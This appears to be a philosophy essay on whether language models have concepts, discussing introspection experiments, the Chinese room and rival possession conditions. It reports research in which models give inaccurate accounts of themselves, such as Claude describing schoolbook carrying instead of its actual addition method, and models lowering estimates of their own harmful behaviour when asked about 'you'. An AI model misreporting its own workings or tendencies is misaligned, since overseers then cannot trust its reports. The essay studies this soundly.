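Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A pianist with cold hands may play badly without having lost any skill. Similarly, a language model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" may be unable to tell you later that B is A. But *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that models easily reverse such sentences when they appear in the conversation. Models can grasp that the relation goes both ways, and the difficulty is in how they store facts during training.

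*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) applies this distinction to the ABAB poem. Because a language model runs many mechanisms at once, one that handles rhyme correctly might stay inactive, receive the wrong input, lose out to a less reliable mechanism, or not have enough computation to finish. GPT-4o would write "soft" in any of these cases, and also if it had no such mechanism.

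Rai and colleagues found that some models that made mistakes when balancing brackets had reliable mechanisms for the task, but other mechanisms outweighed them. When the researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to almost 100 per cent.

In another case, a working part of a network was receiving poor input. Vafa, one of the researchers behind the potemkin study, and his colleagues had earlier trained a network to predict the turns that taxis take in Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal, but they sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did badly when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the city's street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map inside the network, but on the difficult routes the network lost track of the taxi's position on it.

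So far, nobody has shown anything like this for GPT-4o's rhymes. Without such evidence, a defender could explain away any failure by saying that the model had the competence but failed to use it. The appeal to competence becomes a real explanation when researchers find the mechanism, or remove an obstacle and the failure disappears. Llama's improvement after a reminder is a weak case of the second kind, and the bracket experiment is a strong one.

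Success is just as hard to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Eshuijs and colleagues found that it was relying on actors' names, because some appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. When they swapped the names, the model's classification often changed. A model that could both define ABAB rhyme and apply it could be using shortcuts for both. Block's giant table of conversations would have no gap between the two if its author had filled it in carefully, because it would contain both the right definition and a properly rhyming poem. Closing the gap would remove one reason to say that models lack concepts, but it wouldn't show that they have them.

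Suppose that researchers did find a sound mechanism for rhyme in GPT-4o, that it produced the model's explanation and its verdict on "soft", and that something else often chose the last word of a line. If a thinker can have a concept that guides only some of what it does, then GPT-4o has ABAB RHYME and sometimes fails to use it, much as people have EVEN and make mistakes about 798. Others will say that having the concept means having one ability that guides explaining, recognising and writing, and perhaps also that whoever explains the rule is committed to following it. They should conclude that GPT-4o has several separate skills with rhyme and no concept that unites them. Both sides accept that a thinker can misapply a concept, but this doesn't settle how much of a thinker's behaviour the concept has to guide.

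## "I understand": what a model's assurance is worth

If a user had asked GPT-4o whether it understood ABAB rhyme just before it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out", it would very probably have answered yes, and the user would have had no reason to doubt it.

An assurance is evidence that a model uses a word authentically only if the assurance is less likely when the use is performative. A smoke alarm that sounds all day, fire or no fire, tells nobody about fires. The size of the effect follows from a standard rule of probability:

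odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(assurance | authentic) / P(assurance | performative)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model says "I understand" 99 per cent of the time when its use of a word is authentic and 97 per cent of the time when it is performative. A user who starts with even odds then gets

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) ≈ 0.505

so the assurance raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 50.5. Asking again barely helps. Even if every answer were independent of the others, the user would need 108 assurances to reach 90 per cent, and they would not be independent, because the same network produces them all. An admission would be worth more. With these numbers, "I don't understand" comes up 1 per cent of the time in the authentic case and 3 per cent in the performative one, so it would lower the probability to 25 per cent.

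Nobody knows the real rates, because measuring them would require first sorting uses into authentic and performative. But we can ask whether the process that produces the assurance is sensitive to the process that produces the use. If it isn't, the two rates will be about the same.

### A character who understands

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect little sensitivity. A chatbot's conversation usually starts with text, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant and may include sample dialogue. The model continues the conversation as that character would. A helpful assistant who hears about an itchy rash would say "I understand", so the model writes that.

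Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would choose an object and stick to it. The chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the user gives up and has it generate the final answer twice, it may name two different objects. There was never an object that it was thinking of. (Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could fix this by writing its choice in a hidden monologue, and many current models do reason in text before they reply.)

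They conclude that with a chatbot it is role-play "all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. The game doesn't establish that much, and they were writing about models that hadn't been trained on feedback. Someone playing a part can also have the concepts, as the dermatologist who plays a doctor does. But the character would say "I understand" whether or not the network had the concept.

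Training also shapes what models say about themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because its developers trained it to, without examining its own architecture. Training text is also full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can learn to sound introspective without introspecting. Developers can just as easily train a model to say that it has no thoughts, in which case its denials are no better evidence than its assurances.

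Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves are about themselves. They measured how twelve models, some of them the same system with and without extra reasoning, behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the models' behavior, which rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. But models' answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior about as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves matched it better (0.35). Leading models from three companies were no better than small ones at identifying their own tendencies. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to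 lower the models' estimates of how often they would do something harmful, by about 15 percentage points.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found much the same with a personality questionnaire. A model's own rating of how wordy it was hardly predicted how many words it wrote. These studies are about behaviour, not concepts. But if a model's account of itself is mostly an account of AI assistants in general, models with and without the concept RASH will give the same account.

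### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 using several mechanisms at once. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers found no sign that it had used that method. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three other models also add in an unusual way, by storing numbers along a helix and rotating it.

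Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding because nobody had written down how a network should add internally. If so, adding and explaining addition are separate skills, and Claude would have given the same explanation whatever method it had used to reach 95.

The example shows that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be fluent, confident and wrong even when the answer is right. It doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept ADDITION. A child might work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, then tell the teacher about carrying because that is what teachers want to hear. People also invent explanations of their own behaviour without noticing, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

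The two skills can also occur together, as Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to choose on behalf of a hundred invented characters. For example, it had to pick the washing machine that Gregor Samsa would prefer, given each machine's noise, price and other attributes. Each character had a set of random weights for these attributes. The researchers told the model which choices were right but not what the weights were. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the weights.

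Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, so it was choosing well. But the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its choices.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models from these two stages and measured which parts of each network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In the models that described themselves well, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. An investigator could therefore tell the two groups apart, on average, from these measurements alone. In this narrow setting, a self-description can be quite informative, but only because someone has checked where it comes from.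 The early model had learned the preferences and acted on them but still described them badly, so a poor self-description is weak evidence that a model lacks what it is describing.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey used steering to change a model's internal state and test directly whether its reports depend on that state. He found directions for concepts such as BREAD in much the same way as his colleagues found the emotion vectors. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added one of these directions to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

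At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. Even at that rate, someone who thought an injection was as likely as not should be about 87 per cent sure of it after the model reported one and named the concept. This makes the model's report far more useful than the invented assurance at the start of this section.

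Several checks make the result more convincing. The model usually reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it wasn't inferring the injection from its own words. The same injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable. It also did about as well when the instructions let it talk about any concept after saying no, which removed one possible reason for a false yes.

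When Lindsey injected OCEAN, the model once replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. Even when it identified the concept correctly, it often added details that nobody could verify, such as how the thought felt. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense, and Claude said afterwards that this had been an accident. When he also injected BREAD into its earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intended. So Claude's answer drew in some way on its earlier activations, which led it to vouch, in a sense sincerely, for an intention that Lindsey had planted.

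Researchers have repeated the main experiment on open models, whose internals anyone can examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes results for Google's Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and in 39.5 to 41.7 per cent of trials with a moderate one. Its "yes" was therefore worthless as evidence of an injection, and a listener who started at even odds should have become very slightly less confident that there had been one. After post-training, the false alarms disappeared and some real detections remained. In another model, this change came when developers trained it to prefer better replies over worse ones, but not when they trained it only on examples of good replies.

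Post-training also made Gemma say no too often. When the researchers suppressed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. This made a denial much stronger evidence. If there was a 50 per cent chance that there was something to detect, a "no" would have lowered it only to 47 per cent before the change, but to 28 per cent afterwards. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model denied that anything had happened while its internal layers carried clear signs that something had. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any more false alarms.

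Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could do equally well in Lindsey's main experiment by detecting only that something was odd, because its state was unusual on every trial with an injection. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt and a manipulated state, the models couldn't reliably tell which was which.

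This weakens the claim that models monitor their own states, but it doesn't refute it. Singh and colleagues accept that someone can notice a strange thought without knowing where it came from. They also couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, those models could name an injected concept and still copy out the sentence they were reading, so they did not simply mistake the thought for text. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that the plain reports of eight open models carried no information about whether anyone had intervened, although the stated confidence of two of them did. According to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), training can teach quite a small model to report an injection. Its 7-billion-weight model correctly reported a planted thought about volcanoes, a concept that its training on the task had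 not included.

A future model that detected every planted thought and never raised a false alarm could reliably report whether its state for bread was active. But it would have no special knowledge of whether having such a state is enough for having the concept BREAD, just as a person can't settle the dispute between Brandom and Butlin by looking inward. Its report, "the thought is about bread", also uses the word "bread", so anyone who doubted that the model used the word authentically would have the same doubt about the report.

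### The room and the table

People also say that anyone who has talked to a chatbot for an hour can tell that it understands. Their assurance rests on the chatbot's fluency, so it has to pass the same test.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules and sends back answers so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote them. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding, since the person runs it without understanding any Chinese.

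Many critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. The person is like the processor that runs a medical chatbot, which nobody expects to know about rashes by itself. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do everything in their head, and would still not understand Chinese. It is hard to know how far to trust this judgement, because few of us have reliable intuitions about what such a person would understand. To run GPT-3 in their head, a person would need to do about 175 billion multiplications for each token, which would take more than 5,000 years at one a second.

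Block's giant table of conversations, often called Blockhead, illustrates the same point without a person in the room, but nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one in a billion billion of them made sense, the table would need 10⁶² entries to cover a single twenty-word remark.

Real models also work differently inside. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Blockhead has nothing between question and answer to replace. Changing one of its entries would change only that reply, not its other replies about Texas.

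So fluency does show that a real system isn't a look-up table, but it is much weaker evidence that the system has a concept rather than a collection of shortcuts. A person's fluent talk about rashes is good evidence that they have the concept, because hardly anyone can keep it up without knowing what a rash is. But developers train language models on fluent text and reward them for fluent replies, so we should expect a model to be fluent whether it has the concept or only shortcuts. Exam success is also weaker evidence in a model than in a person if models make different mistakes from people.

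### "It tells us that Paris is the capital of France"

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think the observer is right. They start from what they regard as a plain observation. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. If it tells you that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, and you say that Gareth Evans did, it accepts the correction.

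They then argue that such abilities imply others. Anyone who reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and knowing something requires believing it. Answering is an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. Beliefs also require concepts, since nobody can believe that Paris is a capital without the concept CAPITAL. They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours, and they call this the Hog Argument because it goes the whole hog.

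They claim only that talking like someone who understands is strong evidence of understanding, not that it *is* understanding, so the Chinese room and Blockhead don't trouble them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that Jones is the murderer. Jones could conceivably be innocent, but we knew that already, so it gives us no reason to change our minds. Similarly, they say, the thought experiments show only that our evidence about chatbots could mislead us.

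That is a good answer to anyone who relies on the bare possibility of Blockhead. But suppose we learn that Jones is an actor and that the street is a film set. The knife now counts for much less, because people on film sets stand over bodies whether or not anyone has died. Similarly, what we know about how developers train chatbots gives us a particular reason to expect the same words without understanding, though it doesn't show that a chatbot lacks understanding. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that actors recite lines from a script, while ChatGPT correctly answers questions that nobody has asked before, and something in the model has to explain that.

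Cappelen and Dever also defend the observation itself by arguing that people are very good at telling things with minds from things without. They would put the success rate well above 99 per cent, since hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour is a machine. The obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' remarks into canned questions, but they say that it fooled people only briefly. A vice-president who didn't know he was typing to a program called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences.

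But we can't learn from people's record with neighbours and refrigerators how often they see understanding in a fluent machine that has none. Until recently there were no fluent machines to practise on. Nor can we find out by noting that people who talk to Claude at length rarely change their minds, because they would need an independent way to discover that they were wrong. Cappelen and Dever reply that we needn't take seriously the possibility that Claude lacks a mind, because we have no positive reason to believe it. This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, but a sceptic who is merely undecided need not accept it.

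Some observations of chatbots have turned out to be wrong. Anyone who asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 would have said, on the same grounds, that it told them how it did the sum, when it had actually described how a schoolchild would do it. Cappelen and Dever hold that their answers don't depend on a model's inner workings, but correcting this observation required looking inside the model.

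Another critic, whom they call the atomist, accepts that ChatGPT answers questions but denies that it must therefore know or believe anything. They find this hard to take seriously. They argue that if Claude tells Adam that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and Adam says that Claude doesn't know what the capital is, he makes the correct answer look like a fluke and has no reason to rely on the next one. But Adam can rely on his calculator without thinking that it believes anything about square roots. Its correct answers aren't flukes, because its designers built it to give them. Claude's abilities are vastly broader, which may well make a difference, but then the argument depends on that breadth and not on the mere fact that Claude answers questions.

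*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* starts instead from theories of the mind, checks what each requires, and reaches a more modest conclusion. It finds strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leaves open whether their dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires. If that is right, we need separate evidence to conclude that a model believes the answers it gives.

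### "It only predicts the next word"

By the same test, the fact that a chatbot predicts the next word can't show whether it has the concepts it uses, though people often dismiss chatbots by saying that this is all they do. Every language model of the usual kind produces its text one token at a time, whether or not it has those concepts. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, explains in a comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the phrase "predicts the next word" is a popular version of the technical term "autoregressive", which partly describes this way of generating text.

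The fact that a language model predicts the next word doesn't show that this is all it does. Cappelen and Dever compare that inference to arguing that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and therefore just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it can still buy dinner. Cappelen and Dever also consider a more careful version of the argument, which adds that next-word prediction fully explains everything the system does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has explained that understanding, not disproved it. If it doesn't, the sceptic has simply assumed that the system doesn't understand them.

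Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is the same mistake applied to training. A training goal specifies which outputs score better, but not how the network must produce them, and some ways of predicting a word take a good deal of computation. When Claude writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it has to end the second line with something that rhymes and makes sense. Anthropic's researchers found features for "rabbit" active before Claude began the second line, though they had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Claude still produced one word at a time, but it had planned how the line would end.

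Next-word prediction can still be relevant. Butlin's case against GPT-3 also began from what its makers had trained it to do, but it relied on a premise about function that his opponents can examine and reject. They can't assess the objection that a model "only predicts the next word" until someone says what such a system would be unable to do.

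## What would settle the question

The cases above introduced seven conditions for having a concept. The table lists each condition with what researchers have found about current models. "Met" and "unmet" mean that people who accept the condition should largely agree about the result. "Disputed" means that even they could disagree about the facts or about how strictly to read the condition.

| What having the concept requires | Case | Current models | Why |
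|---|---|---|---|
| A state with the function of carrying information about the thing | RASH | Disputed | Feedback training may give a state this function, but only if it rewards true answers about the thing |
| Recombination with other concepts | RASH | Met, about as well as people meet it | Models put familiar words together in new ways, with some failures on unfamiliar structures |
| Membership of a speech community | ARTHRITIS | Disputed | Models adjust to expert usage but may lack the intention to follow it |
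| Inference with commitment | JUSTICE | Unmet | Models draw most of the right inferences but don't answer for their claims as a person does |
| Experience | RED | Unmet in text-only models, disputed in models that take images | A text-only model has never seen red, and nobody knows whether processing an image involves experience |
| An internal representation in use | GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE | Met for some concepts | Changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in fitting ways |
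| Consistent application | ABAB RHYME | Disputed | Models misapply concepts they can define, but so do people |

Some of these entries could change. Marchettoni sets a lower bar for commitment, so he might count that condition as met. New experiments on recent models could change the last entry.

An adult who meets one of the conditions for having a concept usually meets the others. A dermatologist has seen and felt rashes, can imagine a green one, learned the word from other people and has to defend her diagnoses. We can say that she has the concept RASH without deciding which of these facts makes that true.

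The word "mother" used to be like this, because the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother too. In the 1980s doctors learned to transfer an embryo from one woman to another, so the two could be different women. The earlier use of the word didn't determine which of them was the mother. Under English law, it is the woman who gives birth. In 1993 the Supreme Court of California decided for the genetic mother, because she was the one who had intended to raise the child.

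### An argument that neither answer is forced

The hypothesis that neither "yes" nor "no" is forced now has an argument behind it. For a given model and a given concept, it runs as follows:

1. The known facts about the model fit some of the proposed possession conditions but not others.
2. Some of these conditions are rivals: one implies that the model has the concept, and another implies that it doesn't.
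3. Neither our practice of crediting people with concepts nor the premises that every party must accept compels us to choose one of the rival conditions.
4. So the known facts and the shared premises don't force either answer.

The argument leaves the question open only for systems that meet some of the conditions but not others. Whichever condition is right, a snowman lacks the concept COLD because it meets none of them, and a future model that met all of them for RED would have RED.

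Premise 3 is the most open to attack. The shared premises do rule out a parrot that says "it's cold", since it can't recombine COLD with anything and so lacks the concept. But they can't decide between the seven conditions, because the defenders of all seven accept that a thinker can recombine concepts, misapply them and know little about what they refer to. The way we use the word "concept" doesn't decide between them either, even in the few cases where a living thinker meets some of the conditions but not others. Many psychologists credit infants with a concept of a physical object, although infants can't answer for a claim. Brandom's followers say that infants don't yet have concepts in the full sense, and neither side is misusing the word.

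One could accept the argument and still hold that there is a correct answer we don't know. A Roman merchant who mistook an alloy for gold was wrong, even though nobody could yet say what gold was, because gold has an underlying nature that chemists later discovered. Perhaps there is also an underlying nature to having a concept. Or our concept of a concept may be like the old concept of a mother and not yet determine an answer for language models, in which case there is no answer to discover and people will have to decide on one.

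Shea says that there may be one best definition of "concept" because the things we call concepts form a sharp natural kind, or that thinking systems may simply have more or fewer of the relevant attributes. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things are, tend to lose a concept across many tasks. Someone who can no longer name a camel may also fail to pick out its picture, and may draw one without a hump. That suggests that several abilities depend on a single underlying thing. But people born blind reason well about colours they have never seen, so someone can meet the other conditions without the experience. If concepts do form a natural kind, it probably doesn't include all seven conditions.

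### Could one theory simply be true?

A theory can be true even when the evidence doesn't force everyone to accept it. Matter consisted of atoms in 1850, when a chemist could still reasonably doubt it. To refute the argument, then, a critic has to defend one theory of concepts from premises that its opponents share, rather than just point out that philosophers disagree about most things and one of them can still be right.

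Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, makes an unusually systematic attempt to pick a winner. He sorts theorists by their answers to four yes-or-no questions:

- Do language models grasp how words relate to one another?
- Do their words refer to things because of structures inside the model?
- Do their words refer because of outside causes, such as the texts and people that shaped the model?
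- Do only chatbots trained on human feedback get reference from outside causes?

These four yes-or-no questions allow 16 positions, though Søgaard notes that answering "yes" to both of the last two is arguably inconsistent, which would leave 12. He finds that people have defended only five. Bender and Koller answer "no" throughout, Piantadosi and Hill say "yes" only to the first question, and Butlin says "yes" to the first and the last. Søgaard defends a sixth position, "yes" to the first three and "no" to the last.

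His case for inner structures is that researchers can line up the vectors for two languages without a dictionary. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate within one language. But he says such evidence supports only "weak" reference, a link between a model's representations and some other representation of the world, such as a set of images. Harnad could reply that such a link only adds another dictionary. So the argument relies on a premise about reference that a sceptic doesn't share.

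Søgaard argues against Butlin by describing a language model that gets feedback training but already does so well that none of its weights change. On Butlin's view, Søgaard says, the trained model understands language and the original doesn't. If people downloaded copies of both, some of these identical files would understand language and others wouldn't, which Søgaard finds absurd.

It is odd, but not contradictory, for two identical models to have different concepts because of their histories. A perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless, although it is physically identical to a real one. Burge's patient also has different concepts in two communities without any difference inside him. Søgaard thinks that outside causes are a natural way to fix what proper names refer to, so he should accept that two identical models with different histories could refer to different people. His objection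 shows that Butlin's view has an odd consequence, and each side in this debate accepts some consequence that the other finds unacceptable.

### Could new words end the dispute?

The terms "genetic mother" and "birth mother" remove a confusion, but a court must still decide who should raise the child. We could likewise say that a text-only model has BOOK RED and lacks SEEN RED. People would still disagree about which concept explains how someone thinks about tomatoes, and about what to expect from a system that has only one.

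Leighton comes close to saying that the dispute is about words. He proposes asking in what senses, and for which purposes, a model takes part in language, instead of whether it really speaks. He bases this approach on Arthur Fine's attitude to science. Realists and anti-realists about electrons rely on the same experiments but differ over what to add to them. Leighton thinks rival theories of meaning likewise agree on a core of observable abilities. For example, a user asks a chatbot what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that they meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot apologises and describes the Texan city. Whether its words are also about that city depends on the theory, because some theories require intentions and others require causal links or biological functions. Leighton wants theorists to justify each added requirement by what it explains.

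This is good advice, but the common core is smaller than he suggests. He assumes everyone agrees that models have no beliefs, but Cappelen and Dever deny this. His account also concerns what words are about, which is different from who has a concept. He points out that people have to redraw a map of Pittsburgh when the city builds a street. The map is about Pittsburgh because people maintain it, but it has no concept of Pittsburgh.

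### Don't we credit other people on the same evidence?

We judge whether a colleague knows what a rash is by listening to her and watching what she does, not by examining her brain. It can seem unfair to ask more of a chatbot that talks just as well.

The complaint does show that models don't need to be flawless to have concepts, if people have them despite making mistakes and recombining ideas imperfectly. But it doesn't show which possession condition is correct. An ordinary adult who talks well about rashes very probably meets all seven, so we would credit adults with the concept whichever condition mattered.

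Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, adds that a verbal test for people is a stand-in for a test of what they can do. Someone who says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, but can't find either of them on a map, doesn't know where Amsterdam is. A pupil who picks out Pythagoras's theorem from a list but can't calculate with it doesn't understand it. People who can say the words can usually act on them too. GPT-4o's failed rhyme shows that this may not hold for a model, so we have to test the action as well. Current models often pass such tests. They can calculate with the theorem, and those that take images can read a map. Stokhof's point is a reason to test models more widely, but we can't infer from it how they will do.

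### What if having a concept is a matter of degree?

Stokhof also observes that we treat understanding as a matter of degree and judge it against a comparison class. A pupil can understand calculus well for a sixteen-year-old but badly for an engineer. If having a concept works the same way, perhaps a chatbot has the concept RED to some extent, and the question has no yes-or-no answer.

Treating concept possession as a matter of degree still leaves a choice between conditions, because someone has to decide how much each score counts. Suppose a text-only model gets 9 out of 10 for its inferences about red and 0 for experience, while a two-year-old gets 2 and 10. If both count equally, the child averages 6 and the model 4.5. If inferences count three times as much, the model averages 6.75 and the child 4. A defender of phenomenal concepts would give experience nearly all the weight and a follower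 of Brandom would give it very little, so their original disagreement would continue as a disagreement about weights.

### If the best interpretation is all there is

Interpretationism treats behavioural evidence differently because it doesn't require any further fact behind the behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an interpreter can make sense of as rational, given those beliefs and desires. One of its examples is a simulated character, run by a language model, whose description included a plan to give a Valentine's Day party. An observer who didn't credit the character with the goal of holding a party would find little to connect the many conversations it had in a day, or to explain why the party gradually took shape.

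The view extends easily to concepts. If the best way to make sense of a chatbot's questions and advice is to suppose that it believes the user has an allergic rash, then it has that belief, which requires the concept RASH.

On this view the line between authentic and performative use largely disappears. The actor who learned a doctor's lines by sound still uses "erythema" performatively, but only because his behaviour off stage doesn't fit the interpretation that he has the concept. He couldn't say what erythema is if someone asked him over dinner. Any speaker who behaved in every situation like someone with the concept would have it.

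Interpretationists can disagree about whether Block's giant table of conversations has concepts, depending on which facts they let an interpreter use. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers contrasts two versions of the interpreter's task. Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, and so would have to credit the table with concepts if its conversation was good enough. David Lewis imagined in 1974 working out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Lewis's interpreter may look inside, and so could treat the table differently from a network that uses one state for many purposes.

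Researchers can test part of the view by checking whether crediting a model with beliefs helps predict what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports such a test, using 16 prompts that called for different kinds of outputs or decisions. For the most capable models, assuming a single underlying state was enough to reconstruct their behaviour across all the prompts, with scores above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probabilities that models stated in words were also fairly good measures of these states, which makes them much more useful than a model's assurance that it understands. Treating a capable model as a believer therefore works well for these decision problems, though they cover only a small part of what people use models for.

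A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the theory. Chalmers's notion of a quasi-belief allows for this. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines a quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define a belief, but only as a stipulation. We could define a quasi-concept in the same way. Most parties could then agree that a good medical chatbot has quasi-RASH, but they would still disagree about whether a quasi-concept is a concept. Under premise 3, nothing compels us to choose either answer.

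### Whether the question could lose its grip

Murray Shanahan, one of the researchers who described chatbots as playing roles, doubts that this last question needs an answer. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) follows the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who looked for a word's meaning in its everyday use. When Shanahan writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for them where it would be for a person, not that they lack some hidden ingredient.

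Shanahan's example is a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can look inside and change what they say. Shanahan thinks it is natural to talk of belief in situations like this, but a simple chatbot can't take part in them. Such talk becomes more natural as developers let a model take in images, search the web, run programs and control a robot. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he describes this as a gradual closing of the gap between role play and authenticity. When an assistant playing a secretary sends an email, a real email arrives. Many models now do such things, so on his account we need fewer caveats than in 2024 when we say that a model believes something.

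The same paper shows how the way people talk about a strange creature can change. In 2022 the British Parliament passed a law that recognises octopuses as sentient. A commissioned report had listed eight criteria, drawn from behaviour and the nervous system, and found with high confidence that octopuses met seven. People who had spent years watching octopuses also described what they were like. None of this required anyone to find out from the inside what it is like to be an octopus. But we can't simply count how many of the possession conditions in the table a language model meets. The octopus criteria were all meant as signs of sentience, so meeting more of them strengthened the case, whereas the possession conditions are rival accounts of what having a concept is.

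Shanahan (2025) goes further in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. He argues that questions about the selfhood and subjectivity of such unfamiliar systems have no ultimately right answers, only ways of talking that a community may come to find satisfying. He says that questions about how to define a philosophically important word "lose their hold" when we use Wittgenstein's method. Applying this to concepts is a natural extension of his argument, which is about consciousness and selfhood.

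A critic can object that a community may settle on a bad way of talking. People could start saying that chatbots understand them because companies advertise them that way. Shanahan answers that the agreement should come from experience of living with these systems and from research into how they work, which excludes agreement produced by advertising. The table therefore still matters, because someone deciding how to talk about a chatbot needs to know what it can do.

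Stokhof reaches a similar view about "understanding", which he calls a travelling concept, one that changes somewhat as people take it from one practice to another. He says no fixed meaning determines whether it applies to a new kind of system. Cheetahs outrun every sprinter, but we don't enter them in the Olympic Games, because ability alone doesn't make an animal a competitor. Stokhof thinks people will treat AI systems as taking part in a practice if the systems come close to ordinary human concerns and show some autonomy. For now, he argues, chatbots without bodies don't understand language as people do, and anyone who says they do understand it is splitting the concept in two. Systems that also act in the world might bring the two halves back together. That seems easy for some actions, such as booking a table, where the result is the same whoever makes the call. It is less clear that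 a kind message from a machine is the same act as a friend's embrace.

### What a settlement would need

Even if people have to decide the answer, some decisions are better than others. *Charting the landscape of machine understanding* says that a claim about a system's understanding requires an account of what understanding is and how to evaluate it. For concepts, this requires four things.

A claim that a language model has concepts must specify which ones, because a model could have JUSTICE and lack RED. It must also specify what is supposed to have them. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that questions about whether "the AI" thinks or feels presuppose something unified enough to think or feel. A finding about a network's weights may not hold for one conversation, or for a system that combines several models with memory and tools.

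Someone must then defend the possession condition with reasons that don't depend on what it implies about machines. A good reason would be that the condition explains something about people or animals, such as why they can apply what they learn to new cases.

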